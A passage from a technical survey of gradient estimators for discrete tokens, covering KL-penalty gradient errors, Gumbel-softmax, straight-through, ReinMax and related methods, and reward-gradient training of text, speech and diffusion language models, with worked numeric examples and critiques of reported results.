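| k3 | 0.120 | −0.231 | −0.231 | −0.231 |

Of the three estimates, only the one with the wrong average value has the correct average gradient. These results hold only for responses sampled from the current model, π. After the first step on a reused batch, the responses no longer come from π, and the cancellations fail unless the program reweights the samples.

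The k3 gradient at least points towards the reference, and it is zero when the two models agree. Tang and Munos call this incidental, because the effect comes entirely from the terms meant to reduce variance. Multiplying those terms by a number λ leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased but also multiplies the average gradient by λ, so at λ = 0 the penalty has no average effect on the model.

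When the model also maximises a reward, the two divergences have different optimal models. With the intended penalty, the optimal probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). With the exchanged penalty, they equal β π_ref/(c − r), where the constant c makes them sum to 1. Suppose the reference gives A and B equal probability, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and β = 0.1. The optimal probability of B is then about 1 in 22,000 with the intended penalty and 4.8% with the exchanged one.

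To test how much this matters in practice, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Differentiating L directly gave the worst trade-off between reward and divergence at every penalty strength. But the correct gradient and the k3 gradient gave similar trade-offs. They attribute this similarity to the model staying close to its reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal.

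The result changed when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The divergence was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced it, while the k3 gradient made little progress.

### The penalty over a whole response

Even a correct formula for each token can leave out part of the gradient for the whole response. The divergence between two distributions over responses is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over responses. Many programs compute a gradient at each position and add them up, treating the earlier text as fixed, which again omits the effect of an early token on later ones.

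For example, suppose a model and its reference agree exactly on the first token, which is A or B with equal probability. They also agree on the second token after B, but after A their divergence is 0.12. Raising the logit of A makes A more common, which increases the expected total divergence at a rate of 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03. But the gradient computed at the first position is zero, because the models agree there.

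The score-function estimator supplies the missing part if each token's log-probability gradient multiplies the sum of the log-ratios from that position to the end:

Σₜ (Lₜ + Lₜ₊₁ + … + L_T) ∇log π(xₜ | earlier text)

The log-ratios before position t contribute only noise, so the formula leaves them out. In the imitation experiment, using the log-ratios of the whole response reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token method. Dropping the earlier log-ratios, or subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, improved the result further.

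Tang and Munos name several training recipes that these errors might affect, including the open-source training libraries TRL and Open Instruct and the published pseudocode for GRPO, which later projects have copied. They report that Zhang and colleagues, also in 2025, noticed that the k3 gradient enforces the exchanged divergence but treated this as a design choice rather than a mistake.

Their list also includes the code released by Ziegler and colleagues. The 2019 paper, however, subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, as do Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT paper. When the log-ratio is part of the reward, the program treats it as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π, which gives the correct gradient for samples from the current model.

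## Replacing the token by a smooth approximation

Policy gradients use the value of the reward but not its slope. Another group of methods also uses the slope, by replacing the jump between tokens with a smooth change. Some do this throughout the calculation, and others only in the backward pass. Most reduce the noise in the gradient but make it biased.

### Gumbel-softmax

Gumbel-max adds Gumbel noise to the logits and takes the argmax, which is its only step without a useful derivative. In 2016 Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues proposed, at about the same time, to put a softmax there instead:

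yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The output is a list of weights, one for each token, that add up to 1. The positive number τ is the temperature. In the earlier example, the logits plus noise were 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, and Gumbel-max picked the second token. The same sums give these weights:

| Temperature τ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.340 | 0.365 | 0.295 |
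| 1 | 0.310 | 0.617 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

As τ approaches zero, the weights approach a one-hot vector for the token that Gumbel-max would have picked, and their distribution approaches the model's distribution over tokens. As τ grows, every weight approaches one third, regardless of the logits and the noise.

A network that multiplies a one-hot vector by its embedding table can multiply these weights by the table instead, producing a soft token, which is a mixture of embeddings. For any positive τ the weights change smoothly with the logits, so if f is smooth, the pathwise gradient is exact for the average of f over mixtures. However, the model will be sampling single tokens.

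### Bias against variance

The two-token example, in which A has logit θ and earns 1 and B earns 0, shows how large the difference is. Let the reward of a mixture be y, the weight on A, so that the reward is a straight line between the tokens. Gumbel-softmax computes

y = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ + ε)/τ))

where ε is the logistic noise from before. The derivative of y with respect to θ is y(1 − y)/τ. At θ = 0 and τ = 1, y is the noise passed through its own cumulative distribution function, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of y(1 − y) is then 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, while the true gradient is 0.25. Other temperatures give the following results.

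| Temperature τ | Average gradient | Variance of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | below 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 4.1 |

For small τ, the bias in this example is about 0.2τ² and the variance about 1/(24τ). *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators* (Shekhovtsov, 2021) proves more generally that, for variables with two values, the bias shrinks in proportion to τ, or to τ² if f is linear, while the variance grows in proportion to 1/τ.

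The variance grows as the temperature falls because the smooth approximation gets closer to the original jump. A draw with ε = 0.7 has a derivative of 0.22 at τ = 1, 0.009 at τ = 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁹ at τ = 0.01. A draw on the boundary, with ε = 0, has derivatives of 0.25, 2.5 and 25 at the same temperatures. So at a low temperature nearly every estimate is close to zero, and rare draws near the boundary account for almost all of the average. At τ = 0.1 the variance is already more than five times the variance of the score-function estimator without a baseline, which is 0.0625 on this problem.

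Shekhovtsov adds that in a network with L layers of random two-valued units, the chain rule multiplies L of these factors, so the probability of a noticeable gradient falls as τ to the power L. He concludes that very small temperatures are unusable, even if training starts at τ = 1 and lowers the temperature gradually. Jang and colleagues did not lower the temperature below 0.5.

The good results published for BayesBiNN seemed to contradict this, because the method trained networks with two-valued weights at a temperature of 10⁻¹⁰, where the variance should have been enormous. Shekhovtsov found that a hidden issue had turned its estimator into a deterministic version of the straight-through estimator described below, so it had no variance.

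A high temperature also distorts everything computed after the sampling step, because the mixtures go forward through the network. At θ = 1 the model picks A with probability 0.731, but at τ = 1 the average weight on A is only 0.661. In a variational autoencoder with discrete codes, the decoder would therefore learn from codes that it never receives in use. This would also bias the decoder's own gradient, which needed no reparameterisation. Shekhovtsov reports that the accuracy is still fairly good for variational autoencoders, but in a synthetic network with two or more random layers, Gumbel-softmax at τ = 1 had a larger bias than straight-through.

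### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the forward pass exact. The program samples a real token, computes the reward from it, and changes only the backward pass, where it pretends that the sampled one-hot vector was the list of softmax probabilities. In code, this takes one line:

output = soft + stop-gradient(hard − soft)

This expression evaluates to the hard sample, because the two soft terms cancel. Its derivative is that of the soft term outside the stop-gradient.

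Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, trace the idea to the perceptron, a neural network of the 1950s, and credit Bengio and colleagues (2013) with using smooth functions such as the softmax in the backward pass. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the same line of code, with Gumbel-softmax weights as the soft term, to simulations that pick one random reaction after another. The simulated paths still have exactly the right distribution, and the paper reports that the gradients worked well for optimisation despite their possible bias.

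With two tokens, let y be 1 for A and 0 for B, and let p be the probability of A. Straight-through multiplies the slope of the reward at the sampled token by the derivative of the probability:

estimate = f′(y) · p(1 − p)

If f is linear, its slope is the same at both tokens and equals the difference between their rewards, so the estimate is exact and has no variance. Gumbel-softmax, by contrast, is biased even when f is linear. Shekhovtsov considers linearity the main reason the method works at all. He cites evidence that the more units a layer has, the closer the network's output is to a linear function of each unit, at least early in training.

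When f is curved, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Take

f(y) = y + 2y(1 − y)

The added term is zero at y = 0 and at y = 1, so the reward is still 0 for B and 1 for A. With p = 0.8, the true gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16. But the slope of f is 3 at B and −1 at A, so the average slope over samples is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. The straight-through estimate therefore averages −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032, and its updates on average make A, the better token, less likely.

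The average slope is 3 − 4p, which is positive when p is below 0.75 and negative above it. Training would settle near p = 0.75, where the average reward is 0.75, although always choosing A gives a reward of 1. More samples do not help, because the average slope itself is wrong.

Replacing the 2 in the formula with any number c leaves both rewards unchanged but makes the average slope 1 + c(1 − 2p). At p = 0.8, the slope has the correct value of 1 when c = 0, but it is negative when c = 2 and four times the correct value when c = −5. The model never samples a point between the tokens, so nothing in the task determines c. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and treats f's values between the tokens as part of the given problem. When f is a neural network, those values are a by-product of its training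 on real inputs.

Gumbel-softmax can also go wrong with the same reward. Under the soft objective, a mixture with a weight of 0.75 on A gets a reward of 1.125, which is more than either token gets alone, even though the model cannot produce that mixture.

### Straight-through with Gumbel noise

Jang and colleagues also proposed a version that picks the token by Gumbel-max in the forward pass and uses the derivative of the Gumbel-softmax weights, computed with the same noise, in the backward pass. For two tokens, the gradient estimate is f′(y) times ỹ(1 − ỹ)/τ, where y is the sampled token and ỹ is the soft weight.

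In the example with the curved reward, this version averages 0.010 at τ = 1 and 0.134 at τ = 0.1, so it at least has the right sign. At low temperatures, only draws near the boundary matter, and about half of them fall on each side, so the slopes of 3 and −1 get equal weight. Their average is 1, the true difference in reward. Shekhovtsov proves that the bias disappears for every quadratic f as τ goes to zero. But the variance again grows like 1/τ. At τ = 0.1 it is about 1.3, compared with 0.066 for plain straight-through.

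*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) reduces this variance with an estimator called Gumbel-Rao. Many different noise values lead to the same token, and the reward's slope depends only on the token. Gumbel-Rao therefore holds the token fixed, draws more noise values that would also have produced it, and averages the derivative of the soft weights over them. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and requires no further evaluations of f.

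### ReinMax

Liu and colleagues explain what straight-through approximates when there are more than two tokens. They write the exact gradient as a sum over pairs of tokens:

∇E[f] = Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ (f(i) − f(j)) ∇pᵢ

Each term contains the difference between the rewards f for tokens i and j. The straight-through estimator approximates this difference using the slope of f at token j, as if f continued in a straight line from there to token i. This is Euler's method, which is accurate to first order.

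ReinMax, their own estimator, uses the average of the slopes at the two ends. This is exact whenever f is quadratic between the tokens, because the slope then changes at a constant rate. A single sample gives the slope at only one end, but each token of a pair turns up in some of the samples, and suitable weights make the average come out right. For two tokens the weight is half the probability of the other token:

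estimate = f′(1) · (1 − p)/2 for A, and f′(0) · p/2 for B

With the curved reward and p = 0.8, the estimators compare as follows.

| Estimator | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | −0.16 | 0.48 | −0.032 | 0.066 |
| ReinMax | −0.10 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Score function, no baseline | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |

ReinMax removes the bias but has four times the variance of straight-through, mostly because its estimate for the rarer token is large. The score-function estimator does best here because one token with rewards of 1 and 0 is the easiest case for it. It loses this advantage when many other random draws affect the same reward.

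ReinMax still fails on a cubic. For the function 3y² − 2y³, whose slope is zero at both tokens, its gradient estimate is zero at every p.

ReinMax also turned out to be the same as an earlier estimator, ZGR. *Cold Analysis of Rao-Blackwellized Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2023) derives ZGR as the zero-temperature limit of Gumbel-Rao and shows that it has a simple formula. *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (Hooper and Shekhovtsov, 2026) proves the equivalence with ReinMax. The two-token case shows why it holds. At zero temperature, noise just on A's side of the boundary contributes half of the total derivative of 0.16, and noise just on B's side contributes the other half. Averaging over all noise that produces A gives 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, and for B it gives 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. These are the ReinMax weights, (1 − p)/2 and p/2.

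Liu and colleagues tested ReinMax mainly on variational autoencoders with discrete codes, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Averaged over six code sizes, the training loss (the negative ELBO, so lower is better) was 103.2 for ReinMax, 105.2 for straight-through with Gumbel noise, 107.1 for Gumbel-Rao and 116.7 for plain straight-through. ReinMax took no longer per pass through the data than plain straight-through. The gain was less clear on ListOps, a task in which a network has to find the structure of nested list operations. ReinMax reached a test accuracy of 68.1% (standard deviation 1.2 points), and straight-through with Gumbel noise reached 67.3% (standard deviation 2.5 points).

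The versions with Gumbel noise did best at temperatures of 1 or below, where their bias is smaller, while plain straight-through and ReinMax did best at 1 or above. The derivation of the latter two methods' accuracy does not involve a temperature, so raising it only smooths their estimates, with some loss of accuracy.

### Attempts to reduce ReinMax's variance

Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured the gradient noise in a partly trained autoencoder with a code of four variables, each with eight possible values. The standard deviation of the gradient was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They traced the difference to ReinMax's use of the softmax derivative halfway between the probabilities and the sampled one-hot vector, a point that moves with every sample. When they replaced the sample in this calculation with the model's most likely value, the standard deviation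 fell to 2.9, but the bias became too large for training.

They propose two compromises. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy part with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy part, subtracts a similar estimate that varies along with it, and adds back a less noisy estimate of what it subtracted. One of the two had the lowest training loss at five of the six code sizes. They improved on ReinMax by only 0.08 to 0.85, on losses of about 100 to 125, and averaging over noise makes them about three times slower.

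In theory, ReinMax-CV has the same bias as ReinMax. Wang and Bui measured a larger bias, probably because their program, like the public implementations of Gumbel-Rao, leaves out one of the derivatives.

Wang and Bui also asked whether a better approximation of f(i) − f(j) could reduce the bias further. Giving the two slopes unequal weights made training worse. Simpson's rule, the usual next step in numerical integration, needs the slope at the midpoint between two tokens, where f is not supposed to take inputs. Fitting a cubic needs second derivatives, which take too much computation in a large network. They conclude that a plain average is about the best approximation available with only the two end slopes.

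Hooper and Shekhovtsov consider estimators that depend linearly on the loss and are unbiased whenever the loss is linear, a class that contains both straight-through and ReinMax. They derive the estimator in this class with the smallest variance, using a simplified measure of variance that does not depend on the particular loss. One version must also be unbiased for quadratic losses, while another allows some bias for them, and a parameter sets the penalty for that bias.

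With two tokens, requiring the estimator to be correct for every quadratic already fixes both weights, and the result is ReinMax again. The new estimator can differ from ReinMax only when there are three or more tokens. Hooper and Shekhovtsov report that it is competitive with or better than every existing estimator across the settings they tested. He and Wu, who published a competing method, write that it doesn't consistently outperform ReinMax in practice.

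### Finite-order estimators for counts

He and Wu's own estimators, called Fini, apply the same principle to counts. The bump-function proof shows that no weight w(z) works for every smooth f, so He and Wu use one that works for polynomials up to a chosen degree D. Usually many weights meet this condition, and they choose the one with the smallest mean square, which also has the smallest variance.

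For a Poisson count Z with average λ and D = 2, the weight for the derivative with respect to log λ is

w(Z) = (Z + λ)/2

With λ = 2, a draw of Z = 3 has a weight of 2.5. For f(z) = z³, which lies just outside the guarantee, the true gradient at λ = 2 is 50 and the estimator averages 51. The version with D = 3 gives exactly 50.

ReinMax can handle a Poisson count only by treating each possible value as a separate category, which adds noise. The variance of its weight is λ²/2 higher than that of the Fini weight. At λ = 2, the variance is 2.5 for ReinMax and 0.5 for Fini.

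On MNIST autoencoders with Poisson codes, the training loss was 118.6 for the third-order version, 118.9 for the second-order version, 120.1 for a smooth approximation designed for Poisson variables, and 125.9 for ReinMax. On one type of processor, the second-order version took 1.77 seconds per pass through the data and ReinMax took 2.69. In a topic model of newsgroup posts, ReinMax gave the best predictions of held-out text. He and Wu suspect that ReinMax's bias happened to improve this score, because their own estimators stayed close to a low-variance unbiased reference and ReinMax did not.

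A higher degree isn't always better. In He and Wu's tests, the better of the two versions varied by task. The variance of the fourth-order Poisson weight also grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

These weights make sense for counts because 3 lies between 2 and 4. Token numbers are only labels, so a polynomial in them would be meaningless. For one-hot vectors, the second-order version equals Hooper and Shekhovtsov's estimator with no quadratic bias.

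### A path built from diffusion

Gourevitch and colleagues keep the idea of a smooth path from noise to a token but replace the Gumbel construction. Their method, ReDGE, borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from Gaussian noise and removing the noise in steps. At each step, a denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy one. Normally the denoiser is a trained network. If the clean data are one-hot vectors with known probabilities, however, it has an exact formula and needs no training:

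clean estimate = softmax(ℓ + αx/s²)

Here x is the noisy vector, α is the share of the clean signal in it and s is the size of the noise.

Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the Gaussian noise is −0.5, 1.2 and 0.1. At the start there is no signal, so α = 0 and the estimate is the softmax probabilities, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the next step mixes this estimate and the noise in equal parts, x becomes 0.083, 0.723 and 0.095, and the formula gives new weights of 0.41, 0.54 and 0.06. The noise has started to shift weight towards the second token. Further steps sharpen the weights, and every step is differentiable.

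With a single step, the path ends at the softmax probabilities. Sampling a real token for the forward pass then gives the straight-through estimator. ReinMax is another special case. The method still trades bias against variance, because at low noise the path becomes nearly constant with sharp boundaries, as Gumbel-softmax does at a low temperature.

Gourevitch and colleagues report that ReDGE matches or outperforms earlier gradient-based methods on a range of problems, including guiding discrete diffusion models with a reward. They assume that the positions in a sequence are independent given the logits. An autoregressive language model does not meet this assumption, because it computes the logits for each position from the tokens already drawn.

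### Unbiased combinations

A smooth approximation can also reduce the noise of the score-function estimator without adding bias. REBAR, which Tucker and colleagues published in 2017, does this with Gumbel-softmax. The program draws a token x and the soft weights y from the same noise. It then draws a second set of soft weights, ỹ, from new noise that would also have produced x. In its simplest form the estimate is

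(f(x) − f(ỹ)) ∇log p(x) + ∇f(y) − ∇f(ỹ)

The score-function term now multiplies only the difference between the real reward and the soft one, which is small when the approximation is good. The other two terms use pathwise gradients to add back what the subtraction removed.

The bias cancels because of the product rule. The gradient of the average soft reward has two parts: f(ỹ)∇log p(x), from the changing probabilities of the tokens, and ∇f(ỹ), from the changing soft weights for a given token. On average these add up to ∇f(y), so the terms other than f(x)∇log p(x) sum to zero on average. In the two-token example with a linear reward, θ = 0 and τ = 1, the score-function part averages 0.125 and the pathwise terms average 0.167 − 0.042 = 0.125, which together give the true gradient, 0.25. The formula still uses the reward's values between the tokens, but they affect only the variance.

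REBAR evaluates f three times for each estimate, and f must accept soft inputs and be differentiable. RELAX (Grathwohl et al., 2018) removes both of these conditions on f by training another neural network to replace the soft reward.

For autoencoders with two-valued codes, ReinMax reached lower training losses than RELAX, even though RELAX is unbiased and ReinMax is not. Liu and colleagues compared ReinMax with published results for RELAX at three evaluations per estimate. The losses were 97.8 for ReinMax and 102.0 for RELAX on MNIST, and 107.5 and 115.7 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. On simpler problems, with larger batches or fewer random variables, they found that unbiased methods, including plain REINFORCE, did better than ReinMax.

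Nearly all of these comparisons use variables with few possible values. In the autoencoder tests by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and Bui, no code variable had more than 64 possible values, whereas each GPT-2 token has 50,257.

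## What happens when language models are trained through soft tokens

The autoencoders in those tests also draw all their variables at once, whereas a language model draws its tokens one after another, often hundreds of them, and each draw changes the probabilities for the next. To train it through soft tokens, a program has to use the smooth approximation for every token in the response.

### What a whole response requires

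At each step, the program uses Gumbel-softmax to turn the logits into a soft token and feeds this vector back into the model to compute the next token's logits. The reward model then scores the whole list of soft tokens.

Every operation from the first logits to the score now has a useful derivative, including the two kinds of table lookup that blocked backpropagation in the GPT-2 example. A change in the model's weights can affect the score through each token's mixture and through each soft token's effect on later ones. The straight-through version uses the mixtures only in the backward pass.

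The reward model has to be a differentiable network that accepts mixtures of tokens. It multiplies the soft weights by its own embedding table, so each row of that table must stand for the same token as the matching row in the language model's table. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) lists this shared vocabulary as a limitation because it excludes arbitrary external reward functions. For example, a program that runs unit tests cannot run code made of mixed tokens.

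Training through soft tokens also takes more memory than using a policy gradient, which doesn't require the program to store anything for the backward pass while it generates text. Soft tokens require backpropagation through the generation itself, so the program must store or recompute the network's intermediate values for every step. The soft weights also take up memory. A 64-token response with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 3.2 million of them. Nel keeps only the 256 largest logits at each step, which reduces the number to 16,384 but gives all other tokens a gradient of zero at that step.

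The chain of operations is also long. A gradient that travels from the last token to the first through every token in between passes through the whole network 64 times. If each pass multiplied the gradient's size by 1.1, it would grow about 450-fold, and if the factor were 0.9, it would shrink to about a thousandth.

### How a language model reads a mixture

In pretraining, a language model receives only the embeddings of single tokens, so its response to a mixture of embeddings is a by-product of that training, like the values of f between tokens in the earlier examples.

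*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies this response in "soft thinking", a method that feeds a soft token, the average embedding weighted by the model's own probabilities, back into the model while it reasons. The researchers recorded nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics. At each step they compared the model's next prediction after the soft token with its predictions after only the most probable token and after only the second most probable token. The prediction after the soft token was usually almost identical to the one after the most probable token, and often almost completely different from the one after the second most probable token.

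They also built mixtures with a weight of 0.6 on one token and 0.4 on another with a different meaning, and decoded the network's internal vectors layer by layer. Continuations of both tokens were visible in the early layers, but the continuation of the more heavily weighted token became dominant in the later ones.

This matters for training because the straight-through estimator depends on how the output changes near a real token. In the earlier two-token response, the second token earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, and the true gradient for the first token's logit was 0.175. If the expected reward rose in a straight line as the first token changed from B to A, its slope would be 0.7 everywhere, and straight-through would give the correct gradient, 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. If the model's prediction instead followed whichever token had more weight, the expected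 reward would stay near 0.2 until A's weight reached about a half, then rise quickly to 0.9. Its slope at both real tokens would be close to zero, and so would the estimate. This is an extreme case, and Wu and colleagues measured predictions, not slopes, but their results suggest that the straight-line assumption can be poor for language models.

### Text GANs

Researchers ran into these problems before RLHF, when they tried to generate text with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated examples from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which passes easily through the pixels of an image but not through sampled tokens.

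In 2016 Kusner and Hernández-Lobato used Gumbel-softmax to pass the gradient through sequences of discrete symbols. SeqGAN, from the same year, instead used the discriminator's output as the reward in a policy gradient. Real text consists of one-hot vectors, so a discriminator that receives soft tokens can identify generated text by its mixed tokens, and its gradient may then push the generator to make those tokens closer to one-hot instead of writing better text. A policy-gradient GAN avoids this problem because its discriminator receives only discrete tokens, but the generator has to learn from a noisy estimate of the gradient.

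### Speech tokens

Some text-to-speech systems use a language model to turn written text into a sequence of discrete speech tokens, which two further networks convert into sound. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, trained such a language model through Gumbel-softmax, a method they call DiffRO. Their reward model is a speech recogniser that takes the speech tokens directly as input. The reward is the log-probability it assigns to the original text, so tokens that encode the words clearly receive a higher reward.

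They applied DiffRO to CosyVoice 2.0, whose language model has 500 million parameters, and to a version they had fine-tuned on 4,000 recordings of five Mandarin speakers. They compared DiffRO with DPO on the fine-tuned version. The table gives word error rates in percent, measured by running separate speech recognisers on the finished audio.

| Test set | Original | Original + DiffRO | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + DPO | Fine-tuned + DiffRO |
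|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 1.56 | 0.78 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| English | 2.75 | 1.89 | 4.26 | 3.28 | 2.57 |
| Hard cases | 6.91 | 5.58 | 7.90 | 6.74 | 5.83 |
| Japanese | 9.13 | 6.36 | 20.2 | 10.4 | 8.38 |
| Korean | 7.43 | 5.41 | 11.1 | 9.12 | 6.35 |

DiffRO halved the original system's error rate in Mandarin and beat DPO on all five test sets. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the two methods learned from different signals. DiffRO maximised the probability a recogniser gave to the correct text, which is close to what the test measures. DPO learned from pairs of recordings, selected by both error rate and similarity to the speaker's voice from five attempts at each text.

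Gao and colleagues then added further tasks to the reward model, including one that rates sound quality from 1 to 5, and trained the system to reach a chosen quality. This tested whether a reward computed from tokens controls the sound:

| Target quality | Score from the tokens | Score from the audio | Score after re-encoding the audio as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
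| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the token score fell to 2.20, but the audio score fell by only 0.07. Re-encoding the audio and scoring it with the reward model itself gave 3.47, so disagreement between two ways of rating quality explains only part of the gap. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks that produce the sound. The language model had learned to produce tokens that the reward model rated as noisy, but these networks had learned from clean recordings and removed the noise.

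The results for emotion were better. For example, the share of Mandarin samples that a classifier recognised as sad rose from 52% to 76%. But the classifier appears to be the same one that labelled emotions in the reward model's training data, so it is not an independent check.

A policy gradient method such as GRPO can use a score of the finished audio instead. A later paper, *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared DiffRO with GRPO on a harder test, using recognition accuracy as the reward for both. DiffRO lowered the error rate from 4.28% to 3.42% in Mandarin and from 6.07% to 5.69% in English, while GRPO lowered it to 3.71% and 5.97%. Both methods made the voice slightly less similar to the target speaker's, and the effect was a little larger with DiffRO. GRPO deteriorated quickly after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO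 remained more stable.

Adding the two losses together gave higher error rates than either method alone in English, and higher than DiffRO alone in Mandarin. Gao and colleagues traced this to bad samples, such as responses that repeated tokens and never stopped, where the reward gradient was harmful. When they applied the DiffRO loss only to samples with a positive GRPO advantage, the error rates fell to 3.38% and 5.40%. Adding a reward for normal duration, to keep the system from slowing its speech to make it easier to recognise, gave the best results, 3.33% and 5.28%.

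### GRADE and the comparison with PPO

Nel's method, GRADE, applies the same idea to text. Nel used it to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. The reward model was a sentiment classifier built on the same network. Training changed only small added modules and ran for 250 updates, each with 16 responses of at most 64 new tokens.

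| Method | Test reward | Reported gradient spread | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| GRADE with soft tokens throughout | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 | – | 1.5 hours |

The straight-through version earned the highest reward on 25,000 test reviews not used in training. This is evidence that a reward gradient can pass back through dozens of generated tokens and still train a language model. The experiment only weakly supports Nel's broader claim that the method is a simpler, more stable and more effective alternative to reinforcement learning.

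The paper attributes the result to GRADE's gradient variance, which it reports as over 14 times lower than REINFORCE's. That figure comes from the values 0.003 and 0.050, which the paper describes as standard deviations. The ratio of the variances would then be roughly the square of the reported one, or about 200. More importantly, neither value shows how noisy the gradient is relative to its size. Multiplying a loss by 0.01 makes the standard deviation of its gradient 100 times smaller without making the direction any more reliable. GRADE and REINFORCE use different losses, so their gradients can have very different sizes, and AdamW, the optimiser in all the experiments, largely cancels such differences. A fair comparison would divide the standard deviation by the size of the average gradient, as in the two-token examples.

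GRADE with straight-through also moved much further from the original model, with its KL divergence rising to about 10–12 while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. Nel interprets the higher value as a sign of more substantial updates. But a model that moves further from its reference usually has more freedom to raise the reward, so rewards should be compared at equal divergence. The training objective also penalises divergence, with β = 0.1. If the reported divergence is on the same scale as the penalised one, GRADE's penalty is 1.0 to 1.2, which is more than its reward. On the full objective, REINFORCE would then score much higher, at about 0.6 against −0.3. However, GRADE's loss kept falling during training, which suggests that the two scales may differ.

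Several other choices limit the comparison. All methods used the same learning rate, although a rate that suits one may not suit another. REINFORCE took half as long as GRADE, so it could have made twice as many updates in the same time. The comparison left out RLOO and GRPO, which are more common for language models than plain REINFORCE. The results table also leaves out the untrained model, so it does not show how much each method improved on it.

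Nel reports that GRADE's advantage is statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. These tests compare rewards from the last 50 updates, a fifth of training. Successive updates of one model are not independent experiments, so the tests can't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

In the version that used soft tokens throughout, the gradients had to pass through a long chain of steps and exploded, with norms sometimes above 200. Its reward was only about 0.35 in training, where mixtures of tokens were scored, but 0.590 in the test, where real tokens were scored, so the score of a mixture was a poor guide to the score of text.

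These exploding gradients are also evidence against the paper's general theorem, which is that under mild conditions the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the policy gradient. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on the claim that pathwise gradients have lower variance for smooth functions. The cosine example and the two-token example at a low temperature both contradict that claim. According to the paper's own next proposition, the variance rises as the temperature falls.

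The experiment's schedule would have lowered the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, when the temperature was still about 1.82. At a temperature of 2, the three earlier sums of logits and noise (1.81, 2.50 and 0.37) give weights of 0.34, 0.49 and 0.17. The backward pass therefore used very smooth mixtures throughout, which keeps the variance low but can make the bias large. The results do not show how the method behaves at the lower temperatures that would reduce this bias.

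### Reward gradients in diffusion language models

Instead of writing from left to right, a diffusion language model starts with a fully masked response, predicts a distribution for every masked position at once, and fills in a few positions at each step. While a position is still masked, a program can adjust that position's logits to raise the reward before drawing a token. The gradient then only has to pass through the reward model, not through earlier generation steps.

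The reward model still needs an input at positions that have no token. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that can result. If the reward model receives the average embedding, that embedding may be far from any real token's, which makes the score unreliable. If it receives a sampled token instead, the straight-through method computes the gradient at that token's embedding but applies it at the average embedding. Both errors grow as the language model's distribution spreads over more tokens.

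Their method, EntRGi, combines the two inputs at each position:

input = (1 − w) · average embedding + w · sampled token's embedding

The weight w is the entropy of the position's distribution divided by the largest possible entropy. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. For the vocabulary used, the maximum is about 11. A position split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so w is only 0.06 and the reward model receives almost the pure average. At an entropy of 5.5, it receives an equal mix of the average and the sampled token.

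The experiments used Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters. Each method produced four responses per prompt, and the table gives the reward of the best one at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The first row shows the result of sampling without any reward gradient.

| Method | Reward-Bench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four samples | 2.99 | 1.65 | 5.11 |
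| Average embedding | 3.95 | 2.30 | 5.45 |
| Straight-through | 3.62 | 1.87 | 5.11 |
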